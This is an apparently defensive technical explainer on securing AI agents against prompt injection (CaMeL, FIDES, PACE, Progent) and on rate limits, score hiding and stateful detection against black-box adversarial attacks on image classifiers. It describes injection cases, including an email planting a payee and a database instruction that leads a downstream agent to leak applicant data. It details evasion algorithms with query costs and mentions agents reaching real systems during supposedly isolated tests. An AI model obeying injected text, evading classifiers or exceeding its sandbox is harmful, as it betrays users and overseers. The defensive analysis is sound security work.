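CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, goes further and sets what the agent will do before the agent reads any untrusted text. It builds on programmer Simon Willison's proposal to divide the work between two models, one that plans and one that reads. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and Nikolaou and colleagues describe how it works. Maya's request would go through CaMeL as follows.

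1. A "privileged" model receives Maya's request and descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: find this morning's flour invoice, extract the amount, look up the mill's account in the saved payees, and send the money.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it in a variable that the privileged model never sees.
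3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an amount in a fixed format. If the attacker's text takes over this model, it can return a wrong amount, but it can't request a payment.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. The amount inherits the label of the email, while the account number gets the label of Maya's saved list.
5. Before the payment runs, the interpreter gives the call and its labels to a policy, a short Python function that answers "allow" or "deny" and supplies a reason.

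The attacker's account number never becomes the recipient, because the plan takes the recipient from the saved payees. But if Maya had said "pay the account on the invoice", the program would have taken the number from the email, and only the policy in step 5 could have stopped the payment. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, a 2025 review, gives an altered recipient address as an example of an attack that the labels can block. Fixing the plan prevents an attacker from adding actions, and the labels limit what they can do by corrupting the data in the planned actions.

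Untrusted data can still influence which part of a plan runs. If a program pays an invoice that is due this week and otherwise reminds the user, an email with a false date can determine which of the two happens, but it can't add a third action. CaMeL's policies also apply to one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a requirement about the whole task, such as that every security ticket the agent opens must eventually be closed. CaMeLoT also checks the full program against such requirements before any tool runs.

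FIDES is less rigid because its planning model can choose the next step after seeing earlier results, though the software replaces untrusted parts of those results with variable names. The planner can query a quarantined model about a hidden email, such as whether it contains a meeting request, and receive only yes or no. An attacker who controls the email can change that answer but can hardly fit an instruction into it. Letting the answer through is still an exception to the rule against acting on untrusted data, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby et al., 2026) argues that reviewers must examine exactly these exceptions.

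### How many tasks the rules cost

Most of these systems have been tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and workplace-chat software, into which attackers' instructions can be inserted. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and no injections of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. It also used nearly three times as much text, counting both input and output.

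FIDES lost more. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o and recorded the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Workplace chat | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Attackers succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent without checks and never against either agent with them. With checks, the ordinary agent failed so many tasks because reading any untrusted text marked its whole conversation as untrusted, which blocked most later actions. FIDES recovered some of the loss by hiding that text, but it completed only 50 percent of tasks on average, down from 84 percent with no defence. Many of the banking failures had the same cause as Maya's problem. The user asked the agent to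 read a bill and do what it said, and the policy correctly prevented that. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o confused the variable names. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks instead of 41 percent.

The perfect security result calls for caution because the researchers knew the attacks when they decided which data to trust. The benchmark doesn't label data as trusted or untrusted, so they marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. An operator has to assign these labels without knowing where the next attack will appear.

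AgentDojo also suits systems that plan in advance. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks required the agent to change its plan after seeing a result. They built 60 tasks that all require this, in shopping, software development and daily life, and put helpful instructions in the material the agent reads. For example, a checkout page may include an instruction to log in first, which the agent could not have known about when it started. CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. With GPT-4o, the undefended agent completed 53 percent. DRIFT, which also starts from a plan but can revise it, completed 30 percent. Progent, which checks each call against rules that a language model writes and updates, completed 7 percent.

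CaMeL's scores of 77 percent and zero both reflect the choice of tasks, because almost none of the tasks in the first benchmark require replanning and all of those in the second do. An operator can learn more by counting how often real users' requests require replanning. Paying a regular supplier doesn't, so a fixed plan causes few problems there, but booking a holiday probably does.

PACE is meant to avoid the trade-off by checking each call just before it runs against permissions derived from the user's request. With PACE, no attack on gpt-5.6-luna succeeded in AgentDyn, and the model completed 74 percent of tasks, compared with 75 percent without a defense. These are the best results so far, but Li, Wang and colleagues were testing their own system, with policies written for each benchmark. The tested version could also reinstate a call that one of its two checks had blocked, so part of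 their mathematical guarantee doesn't cover it. On a smaller set of AgentDyn cases with the Qwen model, PACE reduced task completion from 67 to 33 percent.

The newest studies disagree about how often attacks succeed against CaMeL. In the PACE experiments on AgentDojo, the worst group of attacks succeeded 28 percent of the time with one model and 36 percent with another. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents, protected each with CaMeL, and found success rates of at most 0.5 percent on each of five models, even without configuring any data policies. Reporting the worst group instead of an average explains some of the difference, but probably not all of it. The teams may also have set up CaMeL differently, which seems a likely cause, and an operator would have to repeat the test on their own installation.

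Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, completion fell by 22 percentage points on average across the five models, but by 13 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. On the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, however, attacks on those two models succeeded only 0 percent and 1.5 percent of the time even without CaMeL, so the benchmark is of little use for measuring how much protection CaMeL adds to them. The researchers warn that GPT-5.5's zero may only mean that the benchmark's attacks are too weak.

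Few teams have tested these systems against an adaptive attacker. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company, tested Progent this way in a study that has not been peer-reviewed. They disguised malicious actions as routine, already authorised steps to try to get the model that writes Progent's rules to loosen them. This attack succeeded 2.6 percent of the time, compared with 4.2 percent for an ordinary attack. But the disguise may have made the agent less likely to obey the injected text, and the test used one small model and one kind of attack. Li, Wang and colleagues gave a search program up to 50 attempts at each of 30 cases. It succeeded in 21 cases without a defence and in none with PACE, though with so few cases this result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 11 percent.

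### Harm within the rules

Even a rule that works perfectly permits some harmful actions. If the mill is dishonest and invoices Maya for flour it never delivered, the rule still allows the payment because the mill is on her list, the amount is under the cap and she asked for it to be paid. An attacker can also cause harm without requesting any action that a rule covers. For example, an email could make the quarantined model return an empty or misleading summary, which might lead Maya to make a bad decision.

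The model can go wrong without an attacker, too. In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to change a password if there has been a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction's description because it was untrusted. The model classified the transaction as suspicious based only on its size and changed the password. The policy allowed the change because the model had used only trusted data.

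### Wrong rules and lost labels

Somebody also has to write the policy. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) points out that policies on the release of data must be written separately for each task. This can't be done by hand for a product with thousands of users, and having a model write them brings back some of the original problem. Li, Wen and colleagues found that Progent often failed to assign the right permissions when an agent had many tools, and ended up blocking nearly all the useful tools late in long tasks. A strict policy can look excellent if nobody measures what it blocks. In one experiment in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), full enforcement cut the rate of successful attacks from 18.5 percent to zero, but also blocked every legitimate request for a privileged action that came from a user or a tool.

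Rules about origin fail if the labels are wrong. Maya's own messages count as trusted, so an attacker can bypass the labels by persuading her to paste text into the chat. Labels can also be lost over time. If the assistant saves a note about the mill's "new bank details" and reads it back next week, the software must still have a record that the note came from an email. *SPA* (2026) addresses this delayed attack by keeping the labels attached to stored data between requests.

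Peters-Gill and colleagues showed how labels are lost when data passes between agents. They asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent fetched the data from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. CaMeL protected this agent and the coordinator, which both treated the text as data. But the coordinator put the summary into its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to the outside address. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data separately and having the interpreter reject any instruction that contained data from a tool. With this change, none of the benchmark's attacks succeeded.

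Rules on tool calls also work only if the agent has no other way to act. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had reached real organisations' systems during tests the companies had believed were isolated.

### Approval by habit

When no rule can settle whether an action is safe, CaMeL and several similar systems ask the user. Costa and colleagues warn of "confirmation fatigue", in which people who see too many requests stop reading them, though they did not measure it. Li, Wen and colleagues' agents stopped to ask for confirmation so often that the researchers had to tell them to finish every task without asking.

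Suppose Maya's assistant asks her to approve 30 actions a day, and one in a thousand is malicious. She will see a malicious request about once a month, after approving roughly a thousand honest ones, and by then she will probably have stopped checking account numbers. If the software instead lets small payments to listed suppliers through and asks only about new accounts, she might see two or three requests a month. That is few enough for her to phone each supplier, using a number that didn't come from the email.

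## Limiting how many queries a user can make and what each reveals

Maya's rules check one payment at a time, so an attacker whose first email fails can send another. Software can limit these repeated tries and reveal less in each answer. Revealing less matters if the attacker uses the answers to choose what to try next. Someone altering a picture to get it past a model may learn a lot from each rejection, whereas a wrong PIN guess reveals almost nothing.

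### Independent guesses

If each of *n* independent guesses succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords* gives a probability of less than 1 in 50,000 that a random person could unlock a device with Touch ID, Apple's fingerprint reader. The device requires the passcode after five failed attempts. If five strangers each tried one finger, the probability that one of them would unlock it is therefore at most 1 − (49,999/50,000)^5, or about 1 in 10,000.

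Enrolling more fingers raises *p*. With five enrolled, it can reach 1 in 10,000, which gives five tries about a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. For Face ID, *p* is less than 1 in a million, so five tries have less than a 1 in 200,000 chance. Apple warns that the chance is higher for twins and for siblings who look like the owner.

These figures don't apply to a thief who has a copy of the owner's fingerprint. If such a copy worked one time in five, the thief would have a 67 percent chance of unlocking the phone within five tries. The limit also applies to each phone separately, so a thief with 1,000 stolen phones gets 5,000 tries and has about a 10 percent chance of opening at least one.

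A cap matters most when guessing is fast. According to Apple's *Passcodes and passwords*, each passcode attempt takes about 80 milliseconds and has to run on the device. At that speed, a thief who could automate the attempts would try all 10,000 four-digit codes in 13 minutes. But an iPhone imposes a one-minute delay after the fourth wrong code, rising to eight hours after the ninth, and restarting the phone doesn't clear the delay. The tenth wrong code locks the phone until somebody connects it to a computer. Ten guesses therefore take more than 12 hours and have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a random four-digit code. Many people don't choose their codes at random, though, and Apple's *About Touch ID advanced security technology* gives "1234" as an example of an easier code to guess.

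### Search guided by scores

If a faulty lock lights a lamp beside each correct digit, the thief can find the code by entering 0000, then 1111, and so on up to 8888. Any position whose lamp never lit must be a 9, so the tenth entry opens the lock. The cap of ten attempts, which held an ordinary guesser to a 1 in 1,000 chance, gives no protection here. The formula for independent guesses no longer applies, because each answer helps the thief choose the next guess.

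A model's confidence score can guide an attacker in much the same way. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) uses a method called natural evolution strategies (NES). To attack the photo service, the attacker would generate a faint random pattern *u* and upload the gun advertisement twice, once with the pattern added and once with it subtracted. If the scores are 0.803 and 0.797 respectively, adding the pattern makes the picture look slightly more like a gun advertisement to the model, so the attacker would subtract it.

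One pattern reveals little about a picture with 150,000 pixel values. The attacker therefore tries *n* patterns and averages them, weighting each by the difference it made:

*g* = (1/2*nσ*) × Σ [*s*(*x* + *σu*ᵢ) − *s*(*x* − *σu*ᵢ)] *u*ᵢ

Here *σ* sets the strength of the patterns, and *g* is an estimate of the gradient. The attacker then proceeds as if they had full access to the model, using *g* in place of the true gradient. Each step takes 2*n* queries, so an attacker with few queries has to choose between better estimates and more steps.

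*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack that does not use gradients. The program covers the picture with faint vertical stripes in random colours, then changes the colour shift in one randomly placed square at a time, keeping each change only if it improves the score. The squares get smaller as the search continues. Against one of the three models tested, the median successful attack took a single query. The stripes alone were therefore enough in at least half of the successful attacks on that model, and no limit on queries could have stopped those.

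### Following the boundary with labels alone

A service that answers only "allowed" or "banned" for each picture gives an attacker no numbers to compare, but the attacker can still search along the boundary where the answer changes.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, the label-only search sketched earlier. The search can start from pure noise. At each step it moves sideways at random, keeping the same distance from the original picture, and then moves a little closer to it. It undoes any step that gets the picture banned. It also adjusts the size of its sideways moves so that about half of them are kept, which suggests that the boundary is nearly flat at that scale.

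The Boundary Attack learns little from the moves it undoes. HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, introduced, makes use of them. Against the photo service, each round would go like this:

1. Take one allowed and one banned picture, test the picture halfway between them, and keep halving the gap until it is tiny. The allowed picture is now almost on the boundary.
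2. Nudge that picture in about 100 random directions. Add up the directions that stay "allowed" and subtract those that turn "banned". The result points roughly towards the allowed side.
3. Move in that direction, then halve the gap to the original gun advertisement again. This usually gives an allowed picture closer to the original than the last one.

*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) compared several of these methods, including RayS, which moves every pixel up or down by the same amount. RayS flips the direction for one rectangle of pixels at a time and keeps the flip if a smaller change is then enough to fool the model.

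### How many queries the attacks need

The figures below all come from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 0.05 lets each value change by about 13 of the usual 255 brightness levels. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, and a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives a particular one. More recently, *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) ran Square Attack against newer models.

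| Attack and source | Attacker sees | Goal | Largest pixel change | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, Ilyas and colleagues | All scores | Targeted | 0.05 | Median 11,550 |
| NES, Ilyas and colleagues | Top score only | Targeted | 0.05 | Median 49,624 |
| NES variant, Ilyas and colleagues | Label | Targeted | 0.05 | Median 2.7 million |
| Square, Andriushchenko and colleagues | All scores | Untargeted | 0.05 | Mean 31 to 197, median 1 to 24, depending on the model |
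| Square, Fu and colleagues | All scores | Untargeted | 0.05 | 2,500 allowed; fooled 85 to 98 percent, depending on the model |
| Boundary, Brendel and colleagues | Label | Untargeted | No fixed limit; as small as possible overall | Mean 1.2 million |
| HopSkipJump, Chen and colleagues | Label | Untargeted | Median 0.057, falling to 0.007 | 1,000, rising to 20,000 |
| HopSkipJump, Chen and colleagues | Label | Targeted | Median 0.329, falling to 0.091 | 1,000, rising to 20,000 |
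| HopSkipJump, Debenedetti and colleagues | Label | Untargeted | 0.031 | Median 3,591 |
| RayS, Debenedetti and colleagues | Label | Untargeted | 0.031 | Median 328 |

The number of queries an attack needs depends on how small the change must be and on the attacker's goal. The Boundary Attack used 1.2 million queries to find the smallest change it could. When Debenedetti and colleagues accepted a change averaging about 7 brightness levels per pixel value, the same attack took a median of 4,555 queries. With 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's targeted changes were 13 times larger than its untargeted ones. The gun seller needs only an untargeted attack and doesn't mind a visible change, so the smaller numbers in the table are the relevant ones for the photo service.

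These small numbers also limit what a cap can achieve. Cutting an attacker from 20,000 queries to 1,000 didn't stop HopSkipJump from fooling the model, but it made the changes in untargeted attacks about eight times larger. That helps the defender if a person will look at the picture or if the attack has to stay invisible for some other reason.

Commercial models may be harder to fool than research models. Brendel and colleagues attacked two models sold by the company Clarifai, which recognised brands and celebrities, and found that most images had to be changed more to fool them than to fool a standard ImageNet model. Debenedetti and colleagues found something similar with a commercial detector of sexual images. They suspected this was partly because real services accept only whole brightness levels, while laboratory attacks often make much finer changes. But both teams fooled the commercial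 models, so an operator can't assume that fooling its own model would take many more queries than the table shows.

### Caps per minute, per day and for life

A rate limit caps the number of queries from each account, address or device in a given period. The simplest version counts queries and resets the count at midnight. With a daily cap of 100, someone can send 100 queries at 23:59 and another 100 at 00:01, so the service has to handle 200 in two minutes.

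A token bucket avoids this problem. Each account has a bucket that holds up to *b* tokens and refills at a steady rate *r*. An upload uses up one token, and the software refuses it if the bucket is empty. The software doesn't need a clock running for every member. It stores the number of tokens and the time of the last upload, and when the next one arrives, it calculates

tokens = min(*b*, tokens + *r* × time since the last upload).

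An account can make at most *b* + *rT* uploads in any period *T*. If the photo service sets *b* = 30 and adds a token every 15 minutes, a member back from holiday can post 30 pictures at once. An attacker can also upload 30 at once, but can average only 96 a day over a long search.

What a query cap protects depends on the period it covers. A per-minute cap mainly keeps the servers from being overwhelmed. In 2019, according to Chen and colleagues, Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute, so an attacker could make 15,000 queries in just over eight minutes. A daily cap can spread the same number of queries over months if the attacker can't get more accounts.

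A lifetime cap offers the strongest protection, but it needs a safe way to reset the count. A phone resets the count when the owner enters the passcode, which a stranger doesn't know. The photo service has no such secret, and a lifetime cap of 1,000 uploads would eventually shut out long-term members. It could instead put a lifetime cap on blocked uploads, or limit how many new versions of a blocked picture a member can submit. The second option would require the software to compare queries to recognise new versions.

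### Days, accounts and money

If an attack needs *Q* queries, each account may make *L* a day, and the attacker has *A* accounts, then the attack takes at least

days = *Q* / (*L* × *A*).

Chen and colleagues found that the untargeted HopSkipJump attack needed 10,000 to 15,000 queries on ImageNet to make changes as small as those of attacks with full access to a model. With a limit of 100 queries per account per day, 15,000 queries would take one account 150 days, but 150 accounts could make them in one day. The limit's strength therefore depends on how well the operator prevents fake accounts. Attacks that need fewer queries also weaken the limit. RayS, with 328 queries, would take one account four days.

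The attacker needs only simple coordination between accounts. A program can use one account until it reaches its cap, save the current picture and continue from the next. HopSkipJump is even easier to divide among accounts, because it sends most of its queries in batches, and the queries within a batch don't depend on each other's answers.

Delaying answers can slow an attacker's search even if the attacker has unlimited accounts. Ilyas and colleagues also fooled Google's image-recognition service, and *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that one of their pictures took about 170 gradient steps and 20,000 queries. Extra accounts could send all the queries for one step at once, but the next step has to wait for the answers. If answers came a day late, 170 steps would take about 170 days. This figure is rough, because an attacker might get by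 with fewer steps by making more queries for each. The photo service would also have to hold the pictures for a day, because publishing one reveals the answer. Few members would accept that delay for every upload, but they might accept it for uploads from new accounts.

Charging for queries also limits attackers, but not by much at past prices. *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack* (2020) put the price of Google's service at $1.50 per 1,000 queries, so 20,000 queries would cost $30. Ilyas and colleagues reported that Clarifai's detector of sexual images cost at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500. At that rate, an attack of 11,550 queries would cost about $22 and one of 2.7 million about $6,500. A spammer might give up at $6,500, but $22 is little to pay for a picture that many accounts can repost.

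### Hiding, rounding and altering the scores

In the NES results, the attacker needed many more queries when the service revealed less. The median rose from 11,550 queries with all the scores to 49,624 with only the top score, and to 2.7 million with only the label.

Ilyas and colleagues built a substitute for the missing scores. They added random noise to a picture many times and counted how often the model still gave the label they wanted. A picture that kept the label in 80 of 100 noisy copies was probably further inside the target region than one that kept it in 60. Each such estimate takes many queries, which explains much of the jump to 2.7 million. But later methods use labels far more efficiently, so this 234-fold increase is a poor guide to what hiding scores achieves today. Untargeted RayS, for example, needs only hundreds of queries and no scores.

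Rounding the scores is a milder option. If the photo service rounds to one decimal place, 0.803 and 0.797 both become 0.8, and the attacker's faint pattern appears to have no effect. But the attacker can use a stronger pattern, or find a picture whose score is close to the point where rounding switches from 0.8 to 0.7 and treat that point like the boundary between two labels. A rounded score shown with the label still reveals at least as much as the label alone.

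A service can also alter the scores to mislead the attacker. One method, AAA, leaves the label unchanged but changes the scores so that the attacker's progress looks like failure. Fu and colleagues showed that an attacker can get around this by switching direction whenever the search stalls, accepting pictures that seem worse until it can't find any more of those either.

They designed Dashed Line Defense to mislead searches in both directions. It changes the reported lead of the top label over the runner-up, measured in raw scores, which can be larger than 1. Call the true lead *m*. The software divides the possible leads into intervals of width *τ* and finds the start of the current interval, *B* = ⌊*m*/*τ*⌋ × *τ*. It then reports one of two values:

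high = *B* + *hτ* + (1 − *h*)(*m* − *B*)

low = *B* + *hτ* − *h*(*m* − *B*)

Each interval contains many narrow bands that alternate between the two formulas. A smaller true lead gives a smaller reported lead in a "high" band and a larger reported lead in a "low" band. The attacker can't tell which kind of band a picture is in.

Fu and colleagues used *τ* = 6 and *h* = 0.3. Suppose an attacker's picture has a true lead of 9.0, which the software reports as 9.9. The next attempt has a true lead of 8.8 but falls in a low band, so the software reports 6.96 and the attacker keeps it. The attacker then rejects a better picture, with a true lead of 8.6, because its reported lead is 7.02, and keeps a worse one, with a true lead of 9.5, because its reported lead is 6.75. To escape, the attacker has to jump far enough to reach the next interval, or sometimes accept pictures that look worse.

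The team tested four versions of Square Attack, including one that switches direction and two that sometimes accept images that seem worse. The table covers 1,000 images that one model, WideResNet-50, initially classified correctly, and gives the percentage it still classified correctly after up to 2,500 queries per image.

| Defence | No attack | Ordinary search | Most damaging of the four searches |
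|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Random noise added to the input (stronger setting) | 95.8 | 53.3 | 53.1 |
| AAA, linear version | 100 | 73.4 | 22.2 |
| AAA, sine version | 100 | 52.4 | 36.8 |
| Dashed Line Defense | 100 | 72.3 | 60.9 |

Dashed Line Defense gave the best result against a determined attacker, and unlike random noise it didn't cause the model to misclassify ordinary pictures. The most damaging search still fooled the model on 39 percent of the images. Fu and colleagues also proved that an ordinary search would almost never succeed against a randomised version of the defence, however many queries it made. The proof assumes, among other things, that the original picture has a lead of at least *τ* and that each step changes the scores only slightly. These assumptions can't have held for all the images in the experiment, because the ordinary search succeeded against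 the randomised version on about 30 percent of them.

The defence also does nothing against attacks that use only labels, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker can ignore the scores and run one of these attacks, such as RayS. Any defence that leaves the labels unchanged has this limit, whether it hides, rounds or alters the scores. Altering the scores makes sense when customers need some measure of confidence, but a service whose users need only a decision can omit them. In either case, the service should apply its own thresholds to the true score, and alter or omit the score only in what it sends out.

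### Blocked queries cost the attacker more

A member can upload hundreds of holiday photos without anyone at the photo service minding, whereas ten blocked gun advertisements may get the account closed. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore count these queries separately:

cost = *Q*_total × *c*₀ + *Q*_flagged × *c*_flagged

Here *c*₀ is the basic cost of any query, and *c*_flagged is the extra cost of one that the model marks as bad. Attackers had been trying to reduce *Q*_total, but at least half of their queries were flagged. RayS needed 328 queries, of which 244 were flagged. If the photo service closed an account after ten blocked uploads, and its model behaved like the one in that test, RayS would use up 25 accounts. If the service only limited each account to 100 uploads a day, one account would be enough for the same attack.

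An attacker can adapt by approaching the boundary only from the allowed side. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to finding the highest floor from which a dropped egg survives while breaking as few eggs as possible. Suppose the line between an allowed and a banned picture has 10,000 steps. Repeatedly halving the gap finds the boundary in about 14 queries, about seven of them flagged. Starting at the allowed end and moving one step at a time takes up to 10,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. As a compromise, the attacker can move 100 steps at a time until a query is flagged, then search the last 100 steps one by one. This takes at most about 200 queries, two of them flagged.

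In the team's tests, searches of this kind cut the number of flagged queries RayS needed to reach a change of 0.031 by a factor of 2.1 to 2.4. Against the commercial detector of sexual images, the number fell from 172 to 79 for a larger, noticeable change. HopSkipJump's flagged queries fell by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8, while its unflagged queries rose by a factor of 350 to 1,400.

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) point out in *Rewriting the Budget* that a large number of unflagged queries can require more accounts than the flagged ones they replace. Their example is the social network X, which caps posts at 2,400 a day and, by their estimate, suspends an account after five to ten violations. An ordinary attack would get an account suspended after about 20 posts. The stealthy version of HopSkipJump makes about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones.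 Those 100 flagged queries use up ten accounts, but the million unflagged ones need about 400 if the attacker opens a new account each time one reaches its daily cap.

Their own method takes both costs into account. If a flagged query costs *c* times as much as an unflagged one, the method tests a point 1/(*c* + 1) of the way from the allowed end of the gap instead of the midpoint. This is ordinary halving when the costs are equal, but if a flagged query costs nine times as much, the point is one-tenth of the way along. The method also moves HopSkipJump's random nudges slightly further into the allowed side, so fewer of them are flagged. Salmani and colleagues report improvements of up to 40 percent over earlier attacks in some settings.

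An operator can use the same idea without closing accounts by deducting more tokens for a blocked upload. Suppose the photo service takes ten tokens from the bucket for each blocked upload and one for each allowed upload, after the model has answered, and lets the balance fall below zero. RayS's 84 allowed and 244 blocked uploads would use 2,524 tokens. With 30 tokens at the start and 96 more each day, the attack would take one account 26 days, compared with about three if every upload used one token. A member with one wrongly blocked picture a week would hardly notice the deduction.

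### Repeated attempts against language models

A language model can answer the same request differently each time, so even an unchanged attack may work on a later attempt. If attempts were independent, success would rise as follows:

| Success per attempt | After 1 attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.1 percent | 1 percent | 10 percent |
| 1 percent | 1 percent | 10 percent | 63 percent |
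| 5 percent | 5 percent | 40 percent | 99 percent |

Real results may not follow this table. Suppose 5 percent of single attempts succeed, averaged over 20 tasks. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success on every task, the attack will have succeeded on almost all of them after 100 attempts at each. If the attack always works on one task and never on the other 19, the rate stays at 5 percent however often the attacker repeats it. An attacker who changes the wording after each failure could do better than either calculation suggests. A buyer comparing models therefore needs to know the attack success rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and whether the attacker could adapt between attempts, as the search program in the PACE test did.

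A cap on Maya's own requests would do little against prompt injection, because the attacker doesn't use her account. Each email the attacker sends her is a separate attempt. The software could limit how many messages from unknown senders the assistant reads per task, which would reduce the number of attempts but might also hide a new customer's order. If the attacker sends one email to each of 100,000 businesses that use the same assistant, a success rate of 0.1 percent still gives 100 successes, even though each business sees only one attempt.

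Attackers may also be able to practise by buying the same assistant, sending emails to their own inbox and seeing exactly what it does with them. The supplier could limit this by capping blocked actions per account, like the photo service's charge for blocked uploads. But the supplier can't enforce a cap if the attacker can run the model on their own computer.

### What limits cost paying customers

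The photo service's members might each upload a few pictures a day, but businesses that buy image recognition from a supplier send far more. A shop that screens 50,000 product photos a day can't work with a daily cap of 100. If the supplier raises the cap to 50,000, an attacker can finish a 15,000-query attack in a morning.

Penalties for flagged queries don't suit this business either. Debenedetti and colleagues note that sexual images are normal input for the commercial detector they attacked, and that every query has the same price. A website that screens its uploads would send such images all day, so the supplier couldn't treat each one as a sign of attack. The website could still penalise its own members, but an attacker who finds out which supplier it uses may be able to buy access to the same model and use it to prepare a picture that gets past the detector, without having any uploads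 blocked on the website.

Suppliers can reduce the conflict by giving customers different limits. A new account might start at 100 queries a day, with higher caps for customers who have verified their identity, signed a contract or paid for several months. This makes each high-limit account more expensive for an attacker to open, although an attacker could still steal a business account and use its limit. Suppliers can also give full scores only to customers who need them, such as a site that sends its most doubtful pictures to reviewers first. Dashed Line Defense wouldn't suit that site, because it can change the lead by up to *τ* and so put the pictures in the wrong order.

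Limits on blocked uploads also affect honest members when the model makes mistakes. Suppose it wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless pictures, and a photographer uploads 20 a day. The service will wrongly block about six of their pictures a month. If it suspends anyone with ten blocks in a month, about 8 percent of such photographers will lose their accounts each month. The antique-pistol collector will probably be suspended much sooner, because the model's mistakes tend to fall on people whose pictures resemble the banned ones.

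An operator can estimate some of the effect on legitimate users before enforcing a limit by running it silently for a few weeks and recording whom it would have stopped. If a daily cap would affect one member in 1,000 each day, a service with a million members would stop about 1,000 people a day. Staff can check a sample of those accounts to see whether they belong to wedding photographers or to people repeatedly uploading the same gun advertisement.

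## Recognising an attack spread over many queries

To limit how many new versions of a blocked picture a member can submit, the photo service's software has to recognise them as they arrive. Stateful detection can do this because the near-copies from a black-box search stand out from what most honest members send, even if each picture looks harmless on its own.

When an upload arrives, the detector works in five steps.

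1. It computes the picture's features, a short description such as a few hundred numbers.
2. It looks up the features of earlier uploads in a store, which may cover one account or all of them.
3. It measures how similar the new upload is to the closest earlier ones.
4. It compares the result with a threshold. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, call a match that is too close a collision.
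5. If there is a collision, it responds, for instance by rejecting the upload or closing the account. Otherwise the picture goes on to the model.

The store also keeps the new upload's features for later comparisons, usually for a limited time.

### Fifty near-copies from one account

The simplest similarity measure is the difference between two pictures' pixel values, but small edits can make this large. Adding 0.05 to each of the 3,072 values in a tiny colour picture moves it a distance of 0.05 × √3,072 = 2.77, although a person would only see a slightly brighter copy. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, therefore trained a small neural network, called an encoder, to describe each picture *x* by a list of 256 numbers, *E*(*x*). (This is Steven Chen, not the Chen who introduced HopSkipJump.) Training made the following quantity as small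 as possible:

‖*E*(*x*) − *E*(*x*′)‖² + max(0, *m*² − ‖*E*(*y*) − *E*(*z*)‖²)

Here *x*′ is a rotated, shifted, brightened or otherwise altered copy of *x*, and *y* and *z* are unrelated pictures. The first term pulls the encodings of copies together, and the second pushes those of unrelated pictures apart until they are a distance *m* from each other. Because the encoder is a learned model, this detector is only partly a conventional safeguard, and an attacker might try to fool the encoder too. The operator can make this difficult by keeping the encoder secret and never revealing its output.

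For each new query, the detector finds the 50 nearest earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances:

distance = (1/50) × Σ ‖*E*(*x*) − *E*(*x*ᵢ)‖

If the average is below the threshold, the operator closes the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that it would flag only 0.1 percent of the training pictures if someone sent them all as queries in random order. They chose 50 neighbours because using fewer would have required a stricter definition of "near" to keep false alarms at 0.1 percent. Using more brought little benefit and would have allowed the attacker more queries before the first possible detection.

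They tested the detector on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten categories. The attacker saw only the model's predicted labels, aimed for one particular wrong label and could change each pixel value by up to 0.05. After each detection the researchers cleared the history, as if the attacker had moved to a new account.

Unmodified attacks still succeeded every time, but NES triggered 6,377 detections on average and the Boundary Attack triggered 288. An attacker would have needed about one account per detection to attack one picture.

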